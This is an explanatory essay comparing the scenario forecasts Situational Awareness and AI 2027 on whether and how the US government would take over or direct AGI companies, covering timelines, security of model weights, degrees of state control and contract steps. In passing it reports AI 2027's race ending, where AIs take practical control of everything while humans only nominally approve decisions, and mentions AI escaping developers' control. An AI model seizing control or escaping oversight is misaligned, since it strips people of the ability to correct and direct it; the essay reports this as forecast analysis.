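# How scenario forecasts model US government takeover or direction of AGI development

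## What scenario forecasts are and what government control can mean

A handful of private companies, the leading ones American, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. AGI would have military uses, and the US government could leave its development to the companies, steer them, or take over the work itself. Since 2024, several writers have tried to predict which of these the government will do, and when. They write scenario forecasts, which are dated narratives of how events could unfold, offered as predictions and not only as illustrations.

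Two scenario forecasts are much better known than the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter "The Project" predicts a government-led AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their story, the government starts tying the companies more closely to itself in early 2027 through contracts, without fully nationalizing them.

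In both texts, superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because of what forecasters call an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. *AI 2027* measures this feedback with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI help makes as much research progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. Better AI raises the multiplier, which brings further improvements sooner. Aschenbrenner's seminar abstract, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), describes hundreds of millions of AGIs compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. If anything like that happened, a government that waited for unmistakable evidence would have only months to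 respond.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from chips and data centers, which are expensive, bulky and fairly easy for a state to count or seize. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are compact and hard to count or seize. In *AI 2027* the leading model is a file of several terabytes, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Much of the argument for government involvement starts from this risk of theft, because few people expect a private company to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service for long.

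### The authors

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, on a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that the company cited a leak of internal information. Aschenbrenner attributes the firing to an earlier memo he had written, which warned that OpenAI could not protect its model weights from foreign spies; OpenAI denies the connection. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay online and launched a hedge fund that bets on AGI, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. The essay circulated among investors, policymakers and national security officials. Some AI safety researchers thought he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. The fund gives him a financial interest in being believed, but also in being right.

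*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit where Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean work and Alexander volunteers. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had written a scenario in August 2021 that anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises policymakers. Dean, then a Harvard student, wrote the compute and security forecasts. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts so that people would finish them. Almost a million people visited the site within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

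*AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay are less independent than they look. Both lead authors worked at OpenAI in the same period and left within months of each other. Lifland says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the first draft of the scenario dates from early 2024, before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. Given the lead authors' shared background, their agreement that things speed up in 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

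### Story, probability and recommendation

A probability estimate attaches a number to an event. For instance, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That estimate doesn't cover what the White House would do in the meantime. A scenario describes the sequence of events, but each added detail makes the story as a whole less likely to come true.

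Lifland told AXRP that the team compromised by writing down what it thought most likely on the large points, including government involvement. For the details, it had to make itself choose something specific, even when that choice was unlikely to be right. The particular goals that the AIs end up with in the story, for example, had, as he recalls, perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario on its claim that the US government gets involved than on the month in which that happens.

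Choosing the likeliest event at every step doesn't solve the problem either. In Lifland's example, a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, so the likeliest outcome each month is that it doesn't happen. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴), so a scenario built from the likeliest outcome each month will include too few drastic events. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably erred in that direction. This matters for predictions about governments, which often act after a shock.

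The two works also differ in how they were made. The *AI 2027* team wrote its scenario period by period, discarded it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises (simulations in which participants play governments, companies or AIs) and comments from more than 100 people. Its predictions are concrete enough to grade, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Aschenbrenner's chapter is less detailed. It gives ranges of years, draws on the histories of Covid and the atomic bomb, and leaves the organizational details for "another day".

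Both texts are presented as forecasts, not recommendations. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", and *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy. By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, in a passage that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes. That advice could be sound even if Congress does not follow it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project also offered advice, publishing a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040.

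In practice, scenario forecasts can mix prediction with recommendation. Most of "The Project" argues that the country needs the government to take charge, on grounds of security, safety and a proper chain of command. Governments often fail to do necessary things, so predicting that this one will take charge requires separate evidence about how officials behave. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" that ends in human extinction and a "slowdown" in which people survive. Most readers will prefer the slowdown, and may take it as a recommendation even if it was not intended as one.

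### The most likely year and the median year

Forecast dates often cause confusion, mostly because forecasters use two kinds. The modal year is the most likely year for an event. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The modal year, the one with the highest chance, is 2027. The median year is 2029, because the cumulative chance is 40% by the end of 2028 and 52% by the end of 2029. The forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking it 75% likely that AGI will not exist by the end of that year.

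Possible delays are one reason the median forecast for AGI tends to be later than the date in a scenario. The AI Futures Project gives a hypothetical example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A scenario made of likely events would leave out all three. But if they are independent, there is about a 66% chance that at least one occurs, and any of them could delay AGI.

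The year in the title *AI 2027* is the mode, or single most likely year, for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2027 when drafting began and 2028 at publication, and Lifland's as 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case. By January 2026 the two medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, and several newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the new medians with the old mode. The forecasts then moved earlier again, and in the November 2026 update Lifland and colleagues all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone comes somewhat before AGI, so its date isn't directly comparable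 with the earlier medians.

Aschenbrenner gives no probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which could mean that 2027 is his most likely year, his median, or a year well before either.

### Degrees of government control

"Nationalization" strictly means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, call this total nationalization and think it unlikely for AI. They expect soft nationalization, in which the government uses a succession of policy levers to gain control over what companies do without taking ownership. They list thirteen sets of levers, many of which have precedents. The table arranges the main possibilities from weakest to strongest.

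| Degree of control | What the government gains | Precedent or example |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings and early access | Knowledge of what new models can do; the company still decides | Voluntary pre-release access under the June 2026 executive order |
| Security conditions in contracts | Rules on guarding weights and vetting staff, for companies that want federal business | Cybersecurity clauses in defense contracts |
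| Officials inside the company | A continuous view of daily work | Resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Seats in management | A vote or a veto on company decisions | The War Industries Board; the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Forced transfer of compute | Power over which project gets the chips | China in *AI 2027*, which sends over 80% of its new chips to one site |
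| Merged national project | One research effort under one chain of command | The Manhattan Project |
| Outright ownership | Legal title to the company or its assets | None close, in Cheng and Katzke's view |

The order is only rough, because ownership and control don't always go together. The federal government has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, but officials don't run its factories. A joint committee with a veto could direct a company's research even if the state held no shares. In the comments on the *Soft Nationalization* post, one of its two authors argues from this that ownership would add little for a government that cares mainly about a few uses, such as cyber operations and weapons. The reader who prompted that reply had reasonably objected that if officials came to believe superintelligence would decide the future of civilization, they would probably find a way around the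 legal and economic obstacles, and the result might be nationalization in all but name. On this view, officials' beliefs about AI would affect how far up the table the government goes more than the law would.

Loose use of the word "nationalization" has also made the scenarios seem further apart than they are. Cheng and Katzke describe Aschenbrenner as predicting that the government will consolidate and nationalize all frontier AI research. But Aschenbrenner writes that The Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization" and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Alexander likewise describes the companies in *AI 2027* as becoming something like defense contractors. Cheng and Katzke's real disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over whether the companies will merge. He expects the leading companies to combine, more or less voluntarily, in a single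 national effort, while they expect separate companies under tightening control.

Events in 2026 have moved attention from ownership to control over particular decisions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a temporary, government-directed restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged ready for release. The government owned no part of the model. Officials, the company and a cloud provider improvised the process, and nobody had settled beforehand who had final authority.

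### What to ask of each scenario

Readers can compare texts this different by asking the same four questions about each. The first is what triggers government action. It may be an event, such as a theft of model weights or a frightening demonstration, or a slower change in what officials believe. The second is when the government acts. Calendar dates change with every revision of the AI forecasts, so it is more useful to ask when the government steps in relative to the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner is sure that the state will step in but unsure whether it will do so a couple of years before the explosion or in the middle of it.

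The table helps answer the third question, what form control takes. The fourth, who ends up deciding, is harder because formal authority may give little real power to an official who depends on the company to explain what its models are doing. It may give the company little real power too. In Lifland's summary of the race ending of *AI 2027*, some humans may still nominally have to approve decisions in 2030, but by then the AIs control practically everything.

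## How Situational Awareness expects the state to take charge by 2028

Aschenbrenner's prediction starts from the claim that if an American company really had superintelligence, the US government would not leave the company in charge of it. Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 podcast interview with Aschenbrenner contains a little evidence for this. Patel had asked people who worked on AI policy in Washington how likely nationalization was, and they told him it was very hard to do and hadn't happened for a long time. When he asked about superintelligence in particular, their answer became "yeah I guess that would be nationalized". Aschenbrenner said this summarized his own view.

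A few conversations don't prove much, and the conditional claim gives no date. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2028 also depends on officials becoming convinced that superintelligence is close. His chapter "The Project" describes how he expects that to happen.

### The belief that would move Washington

In Aschenbrenner's account, officials must come to believe that superintelligence will decide wars. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an earlier chapter of the essay, illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but a US-led coalition of roughly equal size destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

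He then supposes that billions of AI scientists compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year brings at least ten years of progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have the coalition's advantage. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors would find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones would disable missiles before launch. He admits that nobody knows what frictions would slow this down, but his prediction about Washington depends only on officials finding the argument credible.

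### The chain of events and its dates

The table lists the dates *Situational Awareness* gives. The investment figure comes from its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. A cluster is a large set of AI chips that work together.

| Period | AI and the economy | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving; big tech companies earn over $100 billion a year from AI | Each new generation of models wins more attention |
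| 2026/27 | Total AI investment passes $1 trillion a year | The mood turns somber; officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| 2027/28 | Companies train models on clusters that cost over $100 billion; AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs | The Project is under way, having begun between late 2026 and 2028 |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way | The Project tries to manage it |
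| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists | The Project deploys it, first for defense |

Money matters in this chain of events mainly as a signal. Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, to a rate of $2 billion a year by February 2024. If it kept doubling at that pace, he estimated, a big tech company might reach $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026. The first $10 trillion company could follow. He expects people who ignore technical benchmarks to notice that, much as the stock market crash of 2020 made many people take Covid seriously. The signal would still count if it came a year late, but his revenue forecast has not held up so far. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a March 2026 check of the essay's predictions done mostly by the AI model Claude, called revenue his clearest miss, with $60 billion as the best figure so far.

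Situational Awareness next expects scientists, executives and officials to converge on the view that AGI is near, as extrapolations turn into working systems. It expects the first really frightening demonstrations along the way, though it gives no date for them. Its examples are an AI that helps novices make biological weapons and an AI that hacks critical systems by itself. It also expects China to have started a large AGI effort of its own by then.

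Aschenbrenner considers it fairly likely that a major part of what finally prompts the government to take charge will be the discovery that Chinese agents have been inside the American AI companies all along, because every member of Congress would have an opinion about it. He describes several possible shocks without saying that any one of them is required, and he expects the steady improvement in AI to make officials more receptive to each.

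Aschenbrenner's early predictions have held up well. In a New Yorker article quoted in Varun's (2026) *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Stephen Witt lists the vast spending on AI infrastructure, the Chinese spying on AI companies and the AI that outperforms PhDs among the predictions that have come true. The political predictions were lagging when Dubach (2026) checked them in May for *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The AI companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions, though the companies' defense contracts had grown. The spying has so far not had the effect on Washington that Aschenbrenner expected. His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so any verdict is provisional.

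### What Covid and the atomic bomb are meant to show

Aschenbrenner uses two historical analogies to argue that a government that looks uninterested can still act on a huge scale. The first is Covid. In late February 2020, infection numbers already suggested that hospitals would be overwhelmed, yet the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner concludes that officials are bad at foreseeing where an exponential trend leads but react drastically once the threat is close. If he is right, Washington's calm in 2024 was weak evidence of what it would do in 2027.

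Covid is better evidence that the government would move fast and spend heavily than that it would take control. Washington paid drug companies to develop vaccines and left them to do the work. Patel argued in the interview that Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, was the only part of the response that worked and that the private sector had led it. Aschenbrenner answered that the government's large advance purchase commitments had mattered too, and that The Project would resemble Warp Speed, with all the companies taking part. Covid was also a visible threat, with deaths rising every day, whereas the danger from superintelligence is mostly a forecast until one of the frightening demonstrations happens.

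His second analogy is the slow start of the atomic bomb project. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, and colleagues mocked his appeals for secrecy. In 1939 he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. Officials responded by forming an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which did very little. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments would lead to the first reactor, waited months for $6,000 in funding, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

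Situational Awareness uses this history to establish an order of events in which a few people see the possibility, experimental results win over the skeptics, and the government moves once most of the experts agree. The history also shows how long the government can take, since more than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full effort. If the June 2024 essay corresponds to the letter, the same delay ends in late 2026, at the start of Aschenbrenner's window. Counting instead from the somber mood he expects in 2026/27, the delay ends around 2029, with the intelligence explosion already under way. The analogy is therefore better evidence that the government will eventually act than that it will act on his schedule.

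The atomic bomb precedent also offers little guidance on taking over private companies. Fermi was asking the government for money, and there was no private bomb industry to take over. The AI companies have customers, shareholders and hundreds of billions of dollars in outside capital. December 1941 was also the month the United States entered the Second World War, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks The Project will happen even without a major war. He uses other precedents, mostly from the defense industry, to describe the form government control would take.

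### What The Project would look like

Situational Awareness considers a joint venture most likely. The big cloud companies would supply the data centers, the AI companies would supply the researchers and methods, and the government would supply security, money and direction, perhaps through defense contracts. The companies could formally stay private, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are, but the national security agencies would be their most important customer.

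Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge their efforts "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). His precedent is the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which were formally voluntary but made under obvious pressure. In the interview he also mentions a more forceful version, in which the government claims the companies' compute under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing private production for national defense. He doesn't work out the legal route.

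Situational Awareness expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner thinks private money might not be enough. In his chapter on clusters, he extrapolates from a training cluster that costs tens of billions of dollars and draws about 1 gigawatt in 2026 to one that costs over $1 trillion and draws about 100 gigawatts in 2030, which is more than a fifth of US electricity production. By comparison, the Manhattan and Apollo programs at their peaks each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today. He told Patel that companies could probably finance the trillion-dollar cluster, with difficulty, but that doing it fast would take the government. He also thinks AGI itself will probably need only a $100 billion cluster or less, so his funding argument is stronger for running superintelligence at scale than for building AGI.

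The core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information. Patel doubted that the merger would speed anything up, since several teams with different methods would have to agree on how to train one model. Aschenbrenner replied that Google's merger of its two AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind, had been somewhat messy but had produced good results. Patel objected that those groups already belonged to the same company and merged at a much earlier stage.

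Aschenbrenner would also include allies, with an inner circle modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. He would bring in Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for chips, and other democracies for their industry. A wider group of countries, some of them dictatorships, would get peaceful uses of the technology in return for not building superintelligence themselves.

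Private firms would get the civilian uses later. Boeing built the B-29 bomber in the Second World War, then the B-47 and B-52, and used what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. Nuclear power also followed nuclear weapons. Patel found this the least convincing part. He said that by the end of the military emergency, the companies inside The Project would have robot factories and technology decades ahead of everyone else's, and he asked what the rest of the economy could offer them in trade. Aschenbrenner replied that he didn't know and that distribution would be "rough", but he expects the public to have AI throughout, including open models about two years behind the best.

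Aschenbrenner could count a wide range of outcomes as correct. He told Patel that government involvement might mean nationalization, a public-private partnership, a contractor relationship or a government project that absorbs the researchers, and that at the very least intelligence agencies would have to run the companies' security. The weakest version is much more likely than the strongest. Testing the forecast therefore requires checking its specific predictions of the merger, the move to a secure site and the trillions from Congress.

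### Prediction and preference

Aschenbrenner says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI company changed his mind about AGI. He told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about whether a government project would be good. In the essay, he predicts that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He argues that it is the least bad choice and calls it the only sane option, though he grants that perhaps nobody is up to the task.

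Readers have often treated Aschenbrenner's forecast and his recommendation as the same thing. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, fairly describes him as both calling for and expecting a new Manhattan Project. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a sharper criticism and rejects the label "descriptive". It argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival helps to bring about the dangerous race that he says he is only describing. He has had some influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such an effort, credits him with bringing into the mainstream an idea that Silicon Valley had discussed for years. A forecast that persuades officials could come true partly because it persuaded them. It would still be correct, but it would be harder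 to credit to the author's foresight.

### Five reasons for putting the government in charge

Aschenbrenner thinks that whoever directs the first superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. A chief executive could do it without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He doesn't trust the companies' internal checks. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and was forced to take him back within days, which Aschenbrenner sees as special corporate structures collapsing the first time they were tested. By contrast, the American armed forces have long had the means to seize power and haven't used them, which he credits to courts, elections, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders. He would add Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, since even the vice president didn't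 know about the original Manhattan Project, and he wants the AIs themselves to follow the Constitution.

He calls this a Burkean argument, after the 18th-century writer Edmund Burke, who valued institutions that had survived long use. Patel replied that a president with superintelligence could stage a coup too, and that nationalization is hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner considers both arrangements dangerous but thinks the one with two centuries of practice is the better bet. He mostly leaves open whether the old checks would work when soldiers and civil servants are also replaceable.

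**Security** is the most detailed of the five arguments, and Aschenbrenner says it would be enough without the others. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he cites Google DeepMind's 2024 scale of protection for model weights. Protecting them from a state like North Korea would require level 3, and protecting them from the most capable states would require level 4. DeepMind placed itself at level 0. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash program on security, China could probably steal AGI weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would reduce the chance below 10%.

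Situational Awareness calls for security measures that companies would struggle to carry out alone. Data centers would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would go through intense vetting, accept constant monitoring and lose some of their freedom to leave. Running any code would require approval from several people. A company can pay for guards, but it can't threaten to imprison an employee who leaks, and it lacks the National Security Agency's knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work. Competition also discourages companies from taking these measures, because one that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind its rivals, even though the country is better off if all of them accept it.

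Aschenbrenner worries about ideas leaking as much as model weights. Better training methods could help as much as a cluster ten to a hundred times larger, and someone can explain the key points of a method in a short conversation. To show what secrecy can do, he again takes an example from the atomic bomb project. In 1940 Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard talked him out of publishing. German physicists, whose own measurements of graphite were wrong, turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner says that mistake doomed their program.

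**Safety.** Aschenbrenner doubts that companies racing one another would stop to make sure they could control their systems. He thinks ordinary regulation, which takes years to set standards, would be too slow for an intelligence explosion in which the situation changes every week. In his example, tests of a new model's trustworthiness are ambiguous and waiting three months would give more confidence, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current weights and is racing ahead. He wants someone with the authority of a wartime commander to decide what to do. He isn't confident that the government would decide well, only that leaving the decision to startups would be worse.

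*Situational Awareness* predicts that the whole existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The armed forces would have to replace it within years and build defenses against new biological weapons, drone swarms and superhuman hacking. The paper finds it implausible that private executives would decide whether to disable Chinese data centers, so it expects that the military would have to be closely involved in AGI development, whoever owned the company.

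**International stability.** Situational Awareness argues that only a government could negotiate and enforce the international deal it proposes. A lead of two years, rather than two months, would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment, so it recommends pooling Western chips and scientists. It argues that an early treaty with China is unlikely to work, because if a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. It proposes that the United States get clearly ahead first, then offer to share the benefits and promise not to interfere if its rivals accept limits on what they build.

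### Which reasons are also causes

An argument for The Project supports the forecast only if it is likely to move the officials who would create it. The security and military arguments are likely to do so. Officials already have agencies, budgets and careers organized around spies and weapons, so a stolen model or a demonstration of automated hacking would reach people whose job is to respond. The rivalry with China is also likely to move them. When Patel asked what would happen without a close rival, Aschenbrenner agreed that if AGI had arrived in 2005, at the height of American power, there would have been more room for the private sector. He added that Russia, Iran and North Korea would still make government security necessary.

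The chain-of-command argument is a weaker explanation of why the state would take charge. Aschenbrenner is sure that people in Washington will agree with him once they understand superintelligence, and officials plausibly would dislike a private citizen having that much power. But he names no event that would lead them to this view. The nonproliferation deal can't help explain how The Project starts, because The Project would pursue it later.

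Fear of losing control of AI contributes least to the state taking charge in Situational Awareness. The demonstrations that scare Washington show AI's dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems by itself. Aschenbrenner doesn't list an AI escaping its developers' control among them, although he allows that the shock could be "something else entirely". If fear of China and of theft creates The Project, its first budget and managers will probably serve secrecy and speed. Aschenbrenner hopes an American lead will provide time for caution, but somebody will have to choose to use it that way.

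### His own doubts

Aschenbrenner is more certain that the government will step in than that it will do so sensibly. He calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional" and expects it to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as it was with Covid and, at first, with the atomic bomb. His timeline puts The Project about a year before the intelligence explosion, but he told Patel that a crash program begun when it was already "kind of too late" was more likely. A late start would undercut much of his case, because he thinks adequate protection for model weights takes years to build, and the government might end up guarding secrets that China already had.

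He also calls his account of the path to The Project extremely abbreviated, and says that a lot depends on when a consensus forms and which warning shots occur. In the essay's last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he writes that he has almost certainly got important parts wrong, and that the essay sets out the "single most likely scenario" for the decade. That suggests his dates are modes rather than medians. In the interview he allowed that AI progress might stall for lack of training data and AGI might not arrive on schedule, and said that the government wouldn't nationalize anything while the situation was still unclear.

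Among its uncertainties, Situational Awareness dwells most on whether The Project would be competent. It asks how The Project would be organized and how checks and balances would work, and says that hardly anyone has tried to find out. In a footnote, it appeals to people who study the decline of American research institutions to work on the problem. Its notes also acknowledge that the plan gives private firms an unusually large role in building something it compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Companies help make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them hold a finished one.

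## How AI 2027 brings the government in step by step

*AI 2027* describes month by month the organizational details that Aschenbrenner leaves open, and the arrangement is much more modest than a new Manhattan Project. The Pentagon signs a contract with one AI company, officials keep adding conditions, and in October 2027 they amend the contract to create a joint committee of officials and executives. Up to that point, nobody has merged any American companies or taken any property.

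OpenBrain is a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead. Its successive models are named Agent-0 to Agent-5, and its American rivals trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2026, Beijing starts merging China's AI researchers into an effort led by DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese counterpart. This is more than a year before Washington merges any American AI efforts.

| Date | Trigger | What the government does | What it turns down |
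|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI looks useful for cyber operations, data analysis and research | The Defense Department contracts directly with OpenBrain | – |
| February 2027 | A briefing on Agent-2, a strong hacker | Adds security requirements to the contract | Nationalization |
| Later in February | China steals Agent-2 | Sends military and intelligence staff into the company's security team | – |
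| May 2027 | Officials see an early Agent-3; secrets leak by word of mouth | Requires security clearances | – |
| July 2027 | Rivals ask for help; testers find a bioweapons risk | Nothing | Rules that would slow OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | AI research runs at 25 times its normal speed | Wiretaps employees, tightens chip export controls, drafts a plan to seize compute | Arms control talks with China |
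| October 2027 | A leaked memo, a public backlash and fear of the company's power | Creates the Oversight Committee | Replacing the chief executive |

### The contract and the golden eggs

The Defense Department hires OpenBrain in late 2026 through an other transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible federal contract outside the ordinary procurement rules. The contract carries a DX rating, marking it as a high priority for national defense. OpenBrain announces the contract publicly but doesn't draw attention to it, and Pentagon bureaucracy slows the work. In a footnote, AI 2027 says its authors are "not at all confident" in this choice of contract and picked it to be specific.

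As first published, *AI 2027* had the department "quietly" begin contracting at this point. The current web version has it begin scaling up "quietly but significantly", which fits events better. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied the scenario's revenue projections, points out that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That was more than a year before the scenario's date, so the existence of a contract is now a weak test of the forecast. A better test is whether officials use the contract to gain control. In the story, they write most of their demands on OpenBrain into its contract.

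By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and the company keeps the model to itself. Apart from Chinese spies, about 250 people know what it can do. Two hundred work at OpenBrain, and the other 50 are government officials, none of them from Congress: 15 from the White House, ten each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models.

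OpenBrain voluntarily presents Agent-2 to the government in February. Its leaders believe the executive branch is basically the only body that could stop them. They consider Congress and the courts too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. They also hope for favors from the White House, such as less red tape, help with security, a federal override of state AI laws, and perhaps action against their competitors.

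The officials are most interested in hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at it than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but other cabinet members think that would be premature. A staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The President defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's contract.

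This is the only point in the story where a president formally considers nationalization, and he decides on the advice of people from the industry itself. That is plausible for an administration close to Silicon Valley. It also makes the forecast depend on who is advising the President that month, which is harder to predict than the model's capabilities.

### What the theft changes

China steals the Agent-2 weights before the new terms can make a difference. OpenBrain notices and tells the White House, which puts the company "on a shorter leash" and adds military and intelligence personnel to its security team. Their first job is to prevent another theft. The President also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to one heavily protected site. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

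The two forecasts differ most on what leads the government to step in. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese spying to help put the government in charge. In *AI 2027*, China steals the world's best AI model and everyone in the White House knows it, but the same executives keep running the company. The short summary on the *AI 2027* website, however, names the theft as a reason for more government involvement. It adds that officials separately want more control over OpenBrain, and that the company's leaders sign the contract to stay on good terms with the President.

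By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what to do, so they continue to work on security. OpenBrain's staff work in an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies, so research secrets can easily leak. The contract now requires everyone who works on the models to have a security clearance within two months.

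Most OpenBrain employees get a security clearance in time. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathize with AI safety concerns lose their access or their jobs, the last group because managers fear they might become whistleblowers. The company can manage without them because AI already does much of the work. The screening misses one spy. US allies learn little because OpenBrain promised to show Britain's AI Security Institute its models only before deploying them. It counts only public release as deployment, so the promise doesn't cover Agent-3, which is for internal use.

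The clearance rules make OpenBrain more secure and also remove some of the people most likely to object to what it is doing. Five months later, a leak from inside the company leads to the Oversight Committee, the first government measure that has much to do with safety. The committee might never have existed if the rules had removed every potential whistleblower.

### The summer of 2027

In July OpenBrain's American rivals see that they can't keep up and ask for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they are too late because the President already supports OpenBrain. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, to the public. Outside testers had only a week with the model before release. They found that with some retraining it could give amateurs effective help with biological weapons. The government believes that if terrorists obtained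 the weights, there would be a significant chance that they would destroy civilization, but the model is very hard to misuse through OpenBrain's own servers.

The bioweapons finding is the kind of demonstration that Aschenbrenner expects to frighten Washington, but *AI 2027* mentions no government attempt to stop the release and doesn't explain why there is none. A president who believes he is in a race, and who has accepted the company's assurances up to now, might well allow the release. But this is one of the places where a reader could reasonably expect a stronger reaction than the one in the story.

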